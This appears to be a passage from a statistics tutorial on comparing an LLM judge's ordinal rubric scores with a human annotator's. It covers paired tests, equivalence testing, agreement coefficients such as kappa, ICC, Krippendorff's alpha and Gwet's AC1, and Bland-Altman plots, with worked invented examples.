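For Model C, the five differences of size 1 share ranks 1 to 5, so each gets rank 3, and the two differences of size 2 get 6.5 each. The positive ranks add up to 25 out of a possible 28. Under the null hypothesis, each difference could equally well have had the opposite sign, so all 128 patterns of signs are equally likely. Six of them give a total of 25 or more, and doubling 6/128 gives p = 0.094. Software often uses a normal approximation when there are ties or zeros, which here gives 0.05 without a continuity correction and 0.07 with one. For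 Model B, the exact p-value is 0.002, the same as in the sign test.

John Pratt's version of the test ranks the zeros with the other differences, then leaves them out of the sum. Model C's three zeros take up ranks 1 to 3, so a difference of 1 gets rank 6 and a difference of 2 gets rank 9.5. Derrick and White (2017), in *Comparing two samples from an individual Likert question*, simulated paired answers on a five-point scale and found that Pratt's version kept its false positive rate closer to the intended level than the standard version did.

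The null hypothesis is stricter than it looks because it requires the distribution of differences to be symmetric around zero, so a difference of any given size must be equally likely to be positive or negative. This is true if the two raters are exchangeable, meaning that swapping their names would not change the joint distribution of their ratings.

The signed-rank test also assumes that differences between scores can be ranked by size, an assumption missing from many guides. Suppose the annotator gives one response a 1 and the model gives it a 3, while another response gets a 5 from the annotator and a 4 from the model. The test ranks the first difference above the second, which is right only if the gap in quality between levels 1 and 3 is larger than the gap between levels 4 and 5. An ordinal scale gives only the order of the levels, so we can't tell whether it is. *Time for a change*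 (2016), a tutorial on comparing machine-learning classifiers, describes this as a qualitative assumption that differences are comparable, since larger ones count for more but their exact sizes are ignored. Amro and colleagues conclude that the signed-rank test is not a test for ordinal data. The common advice to use it for paired ordinal scores is therefore doubtful, but the sign test is suitable for them.

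Amro and colleagues describe an alternative that Ullrich Munzel published in 1999. It ranks all the scores from both raters together, subtracts the annotator's rank from the model's for each response, and divides the mean of these differences by its standard error. The ranks depend only on the order of the scores, so the steps between scores need not be equal. Model B's rank differences average 4.5 with a standard deviation of 0.91, which makes the statistic 15.6. For small samples, a researcher can get the p-value by randomly swapping the two scores within each pair, which for Model B again gives 0.002. Like the Mann-Whitney test, the method measures the difference by the probability of superiority, here 0.725, but it also uses the pairing.

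### The paired t-test

The paired t-test divides the mean difference $\bar D$ by its standard error, where $s_D$ is the standard deviation of the $n$ differences:

$$t = \frac{\bar D}{s_D/\sqrt{n}}.$$

The null hypothesis is that the mean difference is zero, and the p-value comes from the t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. Ties need no special treatment, and differences of zero stay in the calculation as evidence that the raters are close.

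Model C's mean difference is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.95, so t is 2.33 and p is about 0.04. The three tests therefore gave p-values of 0.125, 0.094 and 0.04 on the same ten differences. A researcher who ran all three and reported only the last could claim a significant bias, so researchers should choose the test before seeing the data. Model B's differences are all exactly 1, so its bias is perfectly consistent, but the standard deviation is zero and t is undefined.

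Averaging the differences treats every step on the scale as equal, a stronger assumption than the signed-rank test makes, but it gives an estimate of the bias in points, with a confidence interval. In Derrick and White's simulations, the paired t-test kept its false positive rate near the intended level throughout. It was also more powerful than Pratt's version of the signed-rank test when the two sets of scores were weakly correlated, especially in small samples. Derrick and White consider the t-test suitable for a five-point item if the categories are equally spaced.

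The t-test doesn't require rubric scores to be normally distributed. Its p-value depends on the mean difference, which is close to normally distributed when the sample is reasonably large, even if the individual differences are not. Many researchers still avoid the test because rubric scores aren't normally distributed.

### Urbano's case against the signed-rank test

Urbano (2026), in *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test*, argues that researchers who fear non-normal data have turned to a riskier test, the Wilcoxon. He writes about information retrieval, the study of search engines, where researchers run two systems on the same search topics and compare their scores on each one. Surveys he cites found that about 65% of papers at the field's conferences use the t-test and about 25% use the Wilcoxon test.

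Urbano traces the habit to textbooks and reviewed 25 of them. Eighteen describe non-parametric methods (methods that don't assume a particular family of distributions, such as the normal) as making no assumptions, and the other seven as making few or fewer. Nine call them "distribution-free". Ten offer a table or decision tree for choosing a test, usually based on whether the data are normal or on the type of scale. Five wrongly apply the t-test's normality assumption to the raw scores, and only two apply it to the mean. Only ten discuss how the test behaves in large samples. About half of the books don't mention that the signed-rank test assumes symmetry.

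The textbooks also disagree about what type of scale the signed-rank test requires. Most of those that choose tests by type of scale recommend it for ordinal data. One argues that the original scores must have equal steps, and another that they need a scale between ordinal and equal-step.

Urbano examined how much asymmetry occurs in practice using 1,209 sets of results from TREC, a long-running series of retrieval evaluations. He compared 53,703 pairs of systems and measured the skewness of their differences, which is zero for a symmetric distribution. He then simulated data with similar skewness but a true mean difference of zero, drawing 100,000 samples for each condition. A test at the 5% level should reject its null hypothesis in 5% of these samples.

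| Skewness of the differences | Test | 50 topics | 500 topics | 5,000 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (about the median in TREC data) | Paired t | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| | Signed-rank | 6.1% | 15.6% | 84.1% |
| 1 (about the 75th percentile) | Paired t | 5.4% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| | Signed-rank | 9.2% | 45.2% | 100% |
| 3 (about the 99th percentile) | Paired t | 7.5% | 5.4% | 5.1% |
| | Signed-rank | 31.6% | 99.2% | 100% |

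Collecting more data therefore fixes the t-test's problem but makes the signed-rank test's worse. Heavy tails and coarse, discrete scores did little harm to either test with 50 or more topics. With only five topics, the signed-rank test almost never rejected the null hypothesis, because its lowest possible p-value is 0.06.

Suppose, for example, that a model gives all 400 responses a 4, while an annotator gives 300 of them a 5 and the other 100 a 1. Both raters average 4, so the mean difference is zero and the t-test gives p = 1. The signed-rank test gives the 300 differences of −1 a rank of 150.5 each and the 100 differences of +3 a rank of 350.5 each. The larger differences are three times the size of the smaller ones but get only 2.3 times the rank, so the two groups no longer cancel out. The negative ranks sum to 45,150 and the positive ranks to 35,050, which gives p = 0.02. With 40 responses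 in the same proportions, p would be 0.43, and with 4,000 it would be far below 0.001.

Whether that result is a false positive depends on the hypothesis. Urbano describes the signed-rank test as formally a test of the median difference. More exactly, in large samples it detects whether the sum of two randomly chosen differences is more likely to be negative than positive. In this example, the sum is negative 56% of the time. The raters are also plainly not exchangeable. But a researcher who used the test to find out whether the model is harsher on average would get the wrong answer.

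Urbano concludes that his field should abandon the signed-rank test. He doesn't recommend the t-test as a replacement in every case. With 50 topics and the most extreme skewness he tried, it rejected the null hypothesis about 10% of the time. He would prefer researchers to move from isolated tests to statistical models that account for several sources of variation together.

### Why another 2026 paper recommends it

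*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives the opposite advice. It recommends the signed-rank test for comparing two systems' numeric scores on the same 15 to 100 items, and introduces evalstats, a software package for analysing small AI evaluations. On simulated scores from 1 to 5, the signed-rank test had a false positive rate of 4.1% and a power of 47%, compared with 4.7% and 49% for the paired t-test and 2.5% and 41% for the sign test. Arawjo found that no test was clearly best, but chose the signed-rank test because it is slightly more conservative in small samples, makes no parametric assumptions and is familiar to researchers.

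The two papers disagree mainly because Arawjo and Urbano simulated different kinds of "no difference". For real benchmark data, Arawjo created the null condition by randomly swapping the two systems' scores on each item, which makes the differences symmetric. His simulated systems also had no true difference, which should produce symmetric differences too. He therefore tested the signed-rank test where its symmetry assumption held, while Urbano tested it on differences that averaged zero but were not symmetric. Urbano gives the same explanation for an earlier dispute in his field, in which the researchers who defended the test had drawn both systems' scores from the same model.

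Sample size also explains some of the conflict. With 50 topics and typical skewness, Urbano's own false positive rate for the signed-rank test is 6.1%, which few people would consider serious. The rate becomes a problem with hundreds of items, which is beyond the range that Arawjo's recommendation covers.

A comparison between a person and a model is closer to Urbano's case. Two AI systems might be nearly exchangeable, but a person and a model seldom are, and unequal spread easily produces skewed differences when most responses are good. We can't tell from TREC data how skewed the differences usually are on rubrics. The paired t-test seems the better default for anyone willing to average the scores. Anyone who isn't can use the sign test or Munzel's rank test, which avoid assumptions about the steps between scores. The signed-rank test is hard to justify either way, because it needs both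 comparable steps and symmetric differences.

Checking for symmetry first doesn't solve the problem because, as *Time for a change* points out, failing to reject symmetry doesn't prove that the differences are symmetric. Likewise, a nonsignificant result in the main test doesn't prove that there is no consistent difference.

### What a non-significant difference means

Suppose that a model and an annotator score the same 50 responses, and the differences between their scores have a mean of 0.2 points and a standard deviation of 1. The standard error is 0.141, t is 1.41 and p is about 0.16. If the true bias were 0.2 points, a test on 50 responses would fail to reach significance more than 70% of the time, so finding that the model "did not differ significantly from the annotator" does not settle whether it is biased.

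The p-value also depends on the number of responses. With the same mean and standard deviation, 10 responses would give p = 0.54 and 200 would give p = 0.005. A researcher who takes a high p-value as proof of a good model therefore has a reason to collect less data.

Like the Mann-Whitney test, the paired tests don't detect Model A's reversed order. The model's differences are 3, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0, −1, −2, −3 and −3, which are symmetric around zero, so all three tests give p = 1.

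### Two one-sided tests

To show that a bias is small, the researcher has to reverse the burden of proof. An equivalence test starts from the hypothesis that the bias is too large to accept and looks for evidence against it. The researcher first fixes a margin $\delta$, the smallest bias that would matter. The usual method, known as two one-sided tests, then tests whether the true mean difference is above $-\delta$ and whether it is below $+\delta$:

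$$t_{L} = \frac{\bar D + \delta}{s_D/\sqrt n}, \qquad t_{U} = \frac{\bar D - \delta}{s_D/\sqrt n}.$$

The researcher can conclude that the bias lies within the margin if the first statistic is high enough, and the second low enough, for each to be significant at the one-sided 5% level. The two tests need no correction for multiple testing, because both must be significant and the true bias can't lie beyond both ends of the range at once. This procedure is equivalent to checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the mean difference lies between $-\delta$ and $+\delta$.

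With 50 responses and a margin of 0.25 points, $t_L$ is 3.18 (p = 0.001), so the model is clearly not harsher than the annotator by 0.25 or more. But $t_U$ is −0.35 (p = 0.36), so it could be more generous by that much. The 90% interval for the mean difference runs from about −0.04 to 0.44. We therefore can't conclude that the model is biased, or that any bias is smaller than 0.25 points.

An ordinary test and an equivalence test can combine in four ways. In these invented studies, the standard deviation is always 1 and the margin 0.25:

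| Responses | Mean difference | p-value of the t-test | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.16 | −0.04 to 0.44 | Undecided |
| 400 | 0.02 | 0.69 | −0.06 to 0.10 | No bias detected, and any bias is within the margin |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.05 to 0.15 | A real bias, but within the margin |
| 200 | 0.40 | below 0.001 | 0.28 to 0.52 | A bias larger than the margin |

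Showing equivalence usually takes more data than people expect. With 50 responses, the 90% interval extends 0.24 points to either side of the mean difference, so the study could show equivalence only if the observed difference were within about 0.01 of zero. An 80% chance of showing equivalence requires about 140 responses if the true bias is zero, 275 if it is 0.1 and 2,500 if it is 0.2.

### Justifying the margin

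The researcher has to choose the margin based on how the scores will be used. If they decide whether responses pass or fail, the researcher can work out how many decisions a given bias would change. On whole-number scores, a mean bias of 0.25 may mean that the model scores one response in four a point too high. If all of those responses should have scored just below the pass mark, a quarter of the decisions would be wrong. If the scores are used only to compare two chatbots, a bias that affects both equally cancels out, so the margin should apply to the difference between the model's biases for each chatbot.

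The margin can also be based on the difference between trained annotators, since it makes little sense to require a model to be closer to one trained annotator than another is. This can produce a very strict margin. Sunkavalli's two trained raters differed in severity by about 1% of the score range, or 0.04 points on a 1-to-5 scale. Showing that a model is within 0.04 points would take more than 5,000 responses even if the model had no bias (again with a standard deviation of 1). Careless annotators would differ more, so almost any model would fall within the margin.

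A margin in points treats the steps on the scale as equal, as the t-test does. An analyst can avoid this assumption by setting the margin for the share of responses that the model scores higher minus the share that it scores lower. In the earlier example with 85 matches, these shares were 12% and 3%. The 90% interval for the difference runs from about 3 to 15 percentage points, so the ratings are equivalent within a margin of 20 percentage points even though the sign test is significant.

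Whichever unit the researcher uses, the margin has to be fixed before anyone sees the differences. A researcher who has already seen an interval from −0.04 to 0.44 might be tempted to set the margin at half a point because the interval fits within it.

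## Coefficients of agreement for ordered scores

Given enough responses, Model A would pass an equivalence test despite nearly reversing the annotator's order. To find out whether two raters agree, we need statistics that compare the two scores for each response. The many statistics of this kind can give very different values for the same ratings because each is sensitive to different kinds of disagreement.

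In the formulas below, $x_i$ is the annotator's score for response $i$, $y_i$ is the model's, and there are $n$ responses.

### Matches and distances

The simplest measures count matches or average the distance between the two scores:

$$\text{exact} = \frac{\#\{i : x_i = y_i\}}{n}, \qquad \text{within one} = \frac{\#\{i : |x_i - y_i| \le 1\}}{n}, \qquad \text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |y_i - x_i|.$$

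Exact agreement, agreement within one point and mean absolute error (MAE) all measure whether the raters give the same response the same score. Model B never matches the annotator exactly but is always within one point, so its MAE is 1. Model A matches exactly on 2 of the 10 responses, is within one point on 4, and has an MAE of 1.8. To compare scales of different lengths, *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides the MAE by the range of the scale, so Model B's error of one point on a 1-to-5 scale becomes 0.25.

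These measures are easy to understand, but a rater can do well on them without any judgment. A model that gives all ten responses a 3 matches the annotator exactly on three of them, is within one point on eight, and has an MAE of 0.9. It beats Model B on exact agreement and MAE, although it doesn't distinguish between the responses at all. The coefficients in the rest of this section are designed to correct, in different ways, for matches that require no skill.

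### Spearman's and Kendall's correlations

Rank correlations measure association, so they address only the question of order. Spearman's correlation replaces each rater's scores with ranks (tied scores share an average rank). It is then the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two sets of ranks, $R(x_i)$ and $R(y_i)$:

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(R(x), R(y))}{\mathrm{sd}(R(x))\,\mathrm{sd}(R(y))}.$$

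Kendall's correlation compares responses two at a time. A pair of responses is concordant if both raters prefer the same one and discordant if they prefer different ones. The usual version for tied data, tau-b, is

$$\tau_b = \frac{n_c - n_d}{\sqrt{(n_0 - n_1)(n_0 - n_2)}},$$

where $n_c$ and $n_d$ are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, $n_0 = n(n-1)/2$ is the number of all pairs, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of pairs that the annotator and the model score as ties.

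Model B orders the responses exactly as the annotator does, so both correlations are 1. For Model A, 32 of the 45 pairs are discordant and none are concordant. Each rater has 8 tied pairs, so tau-b is −32/37, or −0.86, while Spearman's correlation is −0.92. The two coefficients usually differ by more than this. De Raadt, Warrens and colleagues (2021) report in *A Comparison of Reliability Coefficients for Ordinal Rating Scales* that Spearman's correlation is about 1.5 times Kendall's over most of the range. A Spearman correlation of 0.6 in one paper and a Kendall correlation of 0.4 in another may therefore describe equally good models.

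### Quadratic weighted kappa

Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, compares the observed rate of exact agreement, $p_o$, with the rate $p_e$ that would occur if the two raters kept their own distributions of scores but assigned them independently of each other:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance level. For ordered scores, this version has the drawback of treating a gap of one point and a gap of four points as equally bad. Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a weight, and the quadratic version uses the square of the gap, so a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap. If $p_{jk}$ is the share of responses that the annotator scores $j$ and the model scores $k$, and $p_{j+}$ and $p_{+k}$ are the shares of each score for each rater, then

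$$\kappa_q = 1 - \frac{\sum_{j,k} (j-k)^2\, p_{jk}}{\sum_{j,k} (j-k)^2\, p_{j+}\,p_{+k}}.$$

The numerator is the average squared difference between paired scores. The denominator is the average squared difference between every annotator score and every model score. Squaring the differences treats the steps on the scale as equal, as the paired t-test does. De Raadt and colleagues also cite several writers who recommend against weighted kappa because the choice of weights is arbitrary.

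The quadratic weights do make the coefficient easy to take apart. If we divide variances and covariances by $n$, the numerator is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - x_i)^2 = s_x^2 + s_y^2 - 2s_{xy} + (\bar y - \bar x)^2.$$

The denominator is the same without the term $-2s_{xy}$, because independent scores have no covariance. Subtracting the ratio from 1 leaves

$$\kappa_q = \frac{2s_{xy}}{s_x^2 + s_y^2 + (\bar y - \bar x)^2}.$$

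(De Raadt and colleagues divide variances by $n-1$, so their version multiplies the squared mean difference by $n/(n-1)$. The value is the same. Statisticians also know this expression as Lin's concordance correlation coefficient.)

The annotator's ten scores have a variance of 1.21. Model B's scores have the same variance, and their average is one point higher. Their covariance with the annotator's scores is 1.21, so kappa is 2.42/(2.42 + 1), or 0.71. Model A's scores have the same average and variance as the annotator's but a covariance of −1.09 with them, so kappa is −2.18/2.42, or −0.90.

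### Separating order, spread and level

We can also write the formula as a product of three factors, where $r$ is the Pearson correlation between the scores:

$$\kappa_q = r \times \frac{2 s_x s_y}{s_x^2 + s_y^2} \times \frac{s_x^2 + s_y^2}{s_x^2 + s_y^2 + (\bar y - \bar x)^2}.$$

The first factor, Pearson's correlation, reflects whether the two raters order the items the same way, but it is stricter than Spearman's because it reaches 1 only if the scores lie on a straight line. The second factor is 1 if the raters' scores have the same spread, and the third is 1 if they have the same average. Both are lower otherwise. For Model B, the factors are 1, 1 and 0.71, so its coefficient is below 1 only because the averages differ. For Model A, they are −0.90, 1 and 1.

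A kappa of 0.7 could come from a model that orders the responses perfectly but scores too generously, or from one with the right average and spread that often confuses good and poor responses. These problems need different remedies. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, point out that researchers can adjust the average and spread of automated scores afterwards, but can't change the correlation once they have fitted the scoring model. A paper that reports kappa should therefore also report the correlation and the averages and standard deviations of the human and model scores.

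Casabianca and colleagues also note that giving the automated scores the same average and standard deviation as the human ones maximises quadratic weighted kappa. This doesn't always make the scores more accurate. Suppose the annotator's scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the model's correlate with them at 0.6. The model's average squared error is smallest, at 0.64, when its scores have a standard deviation of 0.6, because imperfectly correlated scores should stay closer to the average. Kappa is then 0.53. Stretching the model's scores to a standard deviation of 1 raises kappa to 0.60 but also raises the average squared error to 0.80. A researcher who selects models by kappa would choose the second version despite its larger error.

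### Intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) comes from an analysis of variance, which divides the variation in scores into differences among responses, differences among raters and a remainder. The mean squares for these three parts, $MS_I$, $MS_R$ and $MS_E$, give an estimate of each variance. With $k$ raters, the estimates are

$$v_I = \frac{MS_I - MS_E}{k}, \qquad v_R = \frac{MS_R - MS_E}{n}, \qquad v_E = MS_E,$$

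and the two main forms of the ICC are

$$\text{ICC}_{\text{consistency}} = \frac{v_I}{v_I + v_E},$$

$$\text{ICC}_{\text{agreement}} = \frac{v_I}{v_I + v_R + v_E}.$$

The consistency form of the intraclass correlation (ICC) ignores differences in level between raters, while the absolute-agreement form counts them as error. With two raters, the consistency form is $2s_{xy}/(s_x^2 + s_y^2)$, which is quadratic weighted kappa without the squared mean difference. This is the product of the first two factors above, so it measures order and spread together. The absolute-agreement form is almost the same as kappa in large samples. Model B has a consistency ICC of 1 and an absolute-agreement ICC of 0.73, so readers may miss a bias if a paper reports "the ICC" without naming the form.

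Both formulas describe the reliability of a single rater. Versions for the average of $k$ raters give higher values because errors partly cancel out. *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts* (Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters. Four language models scored 122 medical students' summaries of patient cases on six criteria, with five runs per model. The smallest model, Mistral 7B, had an ICC of 0.88 to 0.92 across its own runs, depending on the prompt, but its Fleiss' kappa, which measures exact agreement among several raters, was only 0.32 to 0.52.

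The gap between the ICC and Fleiss' kappa arises partly because Stadler and colleagues' ICC describes the average of five runs. The standard conversion, $R_1 = R_5/(5 - 4R_5)$, gives a single-run ICC of about 0.59 to 0.70. The remaining gap is unsurprising, since Fleiss' kappa counts near misses as full disagreements. Stadler and colleagues suggest that such gaps may mean the models' scales are offset from the experts', but that can't explain them because both coefficients compare a model only with itself.

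### Krippendorff's alpha for ordered scores

Krippendorff's alpha can handle any number of raters and missing scores, so it suits studies in which each response goes to a different small group of annotators. Its general form is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

When two raters both score every response, $D_o$ is the average squared distance between their two scores for the same response. $D_e$ is the average squared distance between any two scores in the pool, whichever rater or response they come from.

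In the ordinal version, the distance between levels $c$ and $k$ depends on how many scores there are at each level:

$$\delta_{ck} = \sum_{g=c}^{k} n_g - \frac{n_c + n_k}{2},$$

where $n_g$ is the number of scores at level $g$ in the pool. This is the same as ranking all the scores together and taking the difference between the ranks, as in Munzel's test for paired scores. The steps on the scale therefore need not be equal, but the distance between a 3 and a 4 depends on how often the raters use them. In *On Krippendorff's Alpha Coefficient* (2015), the statistician Kilem Gwet objects that such weights are hard to interpret because they change from sample to sample, and proposes fixed ones instead. Two papers that both report an "ordinal alpha" may have used different weights.

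Alpha mainly answers the question about agreement, so a fault in order, spread or level can lower it. The three invented models compare as follows:

| Statistic | Which question it answers | Model A (reversed order) | Model B (one point high) | Always 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | Same score | 20% | 0% | 30% |
| Within one point | Nearly the same score | 40% | 100% | 80% |
| Mean absolute error | Distance between scores | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
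| Spearman's correlation | Order | −0.92 | 1 | undefined |
| Kendall's tau-b | Order | −0.86 | 1 | undefined |
| ICC, consistency | Order and spread | −0.90 | 1 | 0 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | Same score | −1.11 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | Same score | −0.90 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Krippendorff's ordinal alpha | Same score | −0.83 | 0.68 | 0.04 |

(The absolute-agreement ICC can fall below −1 in a small sample because its formula subtracts an allowance for chance differences in level.)

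None of these coefficients is a test for bias, and no single one is enough to answer all four questions. A rank correlation covers order, the two averages cover level, and the two standard deviations cover spread. Any of the last three coefficients in the table can then summarise agreement.

### Whether the choice matters in practice

De Raadt and colleagues compared seven coefficients on simulated ratings and two sets of real human ratings. Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's correlations and the consistency ICC led to the same conclusion about reliability in virtually every case, and quadratic weighted kappa led to the same conclusion as these four in a great many cases. De Raadt and colleagues conclude that, for their data, the choice among these five doesn't really matter.

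This reassurance applies less well when comparing a person with a model. De Raadt and colleagues show that Pearson's correlation, the consistency ICC and quadratic weighted kappa give similar values when the raters have similar averages and variances. Trained people who share a rubric often meet this condition, but Sunkavalli's models differed in severity by up to a fifth of the scale.

Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, found that the choice of coefficient affected which models passed. They compared 54 language models with three annotators on 1,994 answers, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1 for accuracy. Thirty-six models had a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score. Only 27 of these also had a Cohen's kappa with the annotators that was higher than the typical kappa between annotators or less than one standard deviation below it. Han and colleagues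 give the example of a hypothetical model that scores 0.3 points too low and has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of 0.45.

### Lopsided scores

Correlations, ICCs, kappa and alpha all compare the disagreement between raters with how much the responses vary in quality. If two raters have the same average, the variance in true quality is $V$, and each rater adds independent errors with variance $E$, then quadratic weighted kappa is $V/(V+E)$. With $E = 0.5$, kappa is 0.67 if $V$ is 1 but 0.33 if $V$ is 0.25. The raters' errors have the same variance in both cases, but the responses in the second are more alike. A researcher can therefore raise kappa without improving the model by adding some deliberately bad responses to the validation set.

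The effect is largest when nearly all scores are the same. *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric for Automated Essay Scoring* (Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena, 2023) gives an example in which two raters score 1,000 essays and both give almost all of them a 9. The raters agree on 996 essays, but quadratic weighted kappa is only 0.49 because the four disagreements are large compared with the very small variance in the scores.

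Kappa also depends on where the matches fall on the scale. In another of their examples, moving the largest group of matches from a middle score to the end of the scale raised kappa from 0.60 to 0.86. The number of matches and the disagreements stayed the same, but the scores became more varied. *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models* (Albatarni and Elsayed, 2026) also reports that kappa can be unstable or misleading when scores are unbalanced, and that the size of the dataset and the range of scores can cause similar problems.

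The problem is easiest to see with a two-level criterion. Suppose an annotator and a model each mark 100 responses "good" or "bad":

| | Model: good | Model: bad |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator: good | 90 | 5 |
| Annotator: bad | 5 | 0 |

Suppose two raters agree on 90% of responses, and each marks 95% of them "good" and the rest "bad". Independent raters with those rates would agree on $0.95^2 + 0.05^2$, or 90.5%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or −0.05, which is slightly worse than chance. Many researchers find this absurd and call it the kappa paradox.

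### Gwet's AC1 and AC2

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, proposed AC1 as a remedy. His premise is that raters guess on only some responses, so chance can account for only some of their agreement. He can't observe how often they guess, so he estimates it from how evenly the ratings are divided. If half are "good" and half "bad", they could all be guesses, but if nearly all are "good", few can be. With $K$ categories and $\pi_k$ as the average share of ratings in category $k$, AC1 is

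$$\text{AC1} = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k(1-\pi_k).$$

With two categories, $p_e$ is $2\pi(1-\pi)$. As *High Agreement and High Prevalence* points out, $p_e$ cannot exceed 0.5, whereas the chance term in kappa can approach 1. In the example, $p_e$ is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.095, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.095)/0.905, or 0.89.

AC2 extends this to ordered scores. It gives partial credit $w_{kl}$ to a disagreement between levels $k$ and $l$, for instance $1 - (k-l)^2/(K-1)^2$, and replaces $p_o$ with the average credit. Its chance term is

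$$p_e = \frac{\sum_{k,l} w_{kl}}{K(K-1)}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k(1-\pi_k).$$

Gwet's main argument is that kappa can fall even when the raters are just as accurate. Suppose two raters each judge 95% of good responses and 95% of bad responses correctly, and make their errors independently. They agree 90.5% of the time however many responses are bad, but his formulas give a kappa of 0.81 if half the responses are bad and 0.45 if 5% are. A low kappa might therefore be due only to a lopsided sample. Kappa is also unstable in such samples. If the two raters in the table had both marked the same two responses "bad", and each had marked only three others "bad" alone, kappa would have risen from −0.05 to 0.37, while AC1 would have risen only from 0.89 to 0.93.

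Vach and Gerke (2023) argue in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* that high agreement is easier to reach when scores are lopsided, so a given rate of agreement should then yield a lower coefficient. AC1 instead rises as scores become more lopsided, if the rate of agreement stays fixed. They trace this to AC1's term for chance agreement, $2\pi(1-\pi)$, which is the probability that two independent raters would disagree if each rated a share $\pi$ of responses "good". Two independent raters who each mark 90% of responses "good" have an AC1 of about 0.78. Even at 80% agreement, the lowest possible for those shares, AC1 is 0.76 and kappa is −0.11.

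The raters in the example with 100 responses also agreed as little as possible, since each marked five responses "bad" and they had none of these in common. If the model is meant to find bad responses, it failed every time, so a kappa near zero describes it fairly and an AC1 of 0.89 does not. A model that marked all 100 "good" would have an even higher AC1, 0.95.

AC2 has the same weakness on longer scales. With quadratic weights on the 1-to-5 scale, it is 0.77 for Model B and still positive, at 0.06, for Model A despite its reversed order. The model that always gives a 3 has the highest value, 0.84.

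Gwet also argues that AC1 is less biased than kappa. Vach and Gerke reply that he measures bias against a "true" agreement defined by his own theory of guessing, so AC1 naturally comes closer to it. For the raters who are right 95% of the time, the fall in kappa reflects a real weakness in their ratings, because when 5% of responses are bad, half of those that each rater marks "bad" are good.

Vach and Gerke's position is stronger when a model's scores are meant to distinguish between responses. Gwet is right that a low kappa based on five bad responses is weak evidence against a model, but that doesn't make a high AC1 based on the same responses evidence in its favor. The researcher needs more bad responses. Until then, the table of counts is more informative than either coefficient because it shows that the model rated none of the five as bad.

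### Plotting the differences

Any single coefficient averages over the whole scale, so it can't show where on the scale two raters disagree. In the 1980s, the statisticians Martin Bland and Douglas Altman popularised a plot for comparing two methods of medical measurement that does show this. Each response is a point. Its height is the difference between the two scores, $D_i = y_i - x_i$, and its horizontal position is their average. The plot has a horizontal line at the mean difference and two more at the limits of agreement:

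$$\bar D \pm 1.96\, s_D.$$

If the differences are roughly normally distributed, about 95% of them lie between the limits. The limits describe the differences for individual responses, so, unlike a confidence interval for the mean difference, they don't narrow towards a single value as the sample grows. The researcher judges whether differences that large would be acceptable in use.

An invented Model D avoids the ends of the scale:

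| Response | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Model D | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Difference | +1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Both raters average 3, so no test of bias would detect a difference. The correlation is 0.91, and quadratic weighted kappa is 0.77, higher than Model B's. But Model D never gives a 1 or a 5, so it would be useless for finding the very worst or best responses. On the plot, the mean difference is zero and the limits are about −1.6 and 1.6, but the points slope down from +1 on the left to −1 on the right.

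The slope reliably indicates unequal spread because the covariance between the difference and the average is half the difference between the variances, $(s_y^2 - s_x^2)/2$. This is why the horizontal axis shows the average of the scores. If it showed the annotator's score instead, the points would slope downwards even for two raters with equal spread, unless their scores were perfectly correlated.

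The second factor of kappa, 0.84, would also have shown that Model D's spread is wrong, but kappa's factors would not have shown where on the scale the problem is. A plot of the decompiled-code scores from the first section would show a gap only at the low end, among the raw versions.

Whole-number scores make the plot harder to read because many points coincide, so the size of each point should show how many responses it represents. The limits are also rough on a short scale. Model A's are −4.4 and 4.4, although two scores from 1 to 5 can't differ by more than 4. A simpler alternative is to count the differences of each size. Stadler and colleagues did this with stacked bars that show, for each criterion, how many of a model's scores equalled the experts' score and how many were one or two points higher or lower. The bars show the direction and size of the errors but, unlike the plot, not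 whether the errors depend on the quality of the response.

### Verbal bands

Researchers often translate a coefficient into words, usually with the bands that Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977:

| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
| 0 or below | Poor |
| 0.00 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1.00 | Almost perfect |

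Landis and Koch acknowledged that their divisions of the kappa scale were arbitrary but recommended them as a useful guideline, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. The divisions are not based on any study of consequences, so a kappa of 0.65 is "substantial" whether the scores are used to award diplomas or to compare the friendliness of two chatbots.

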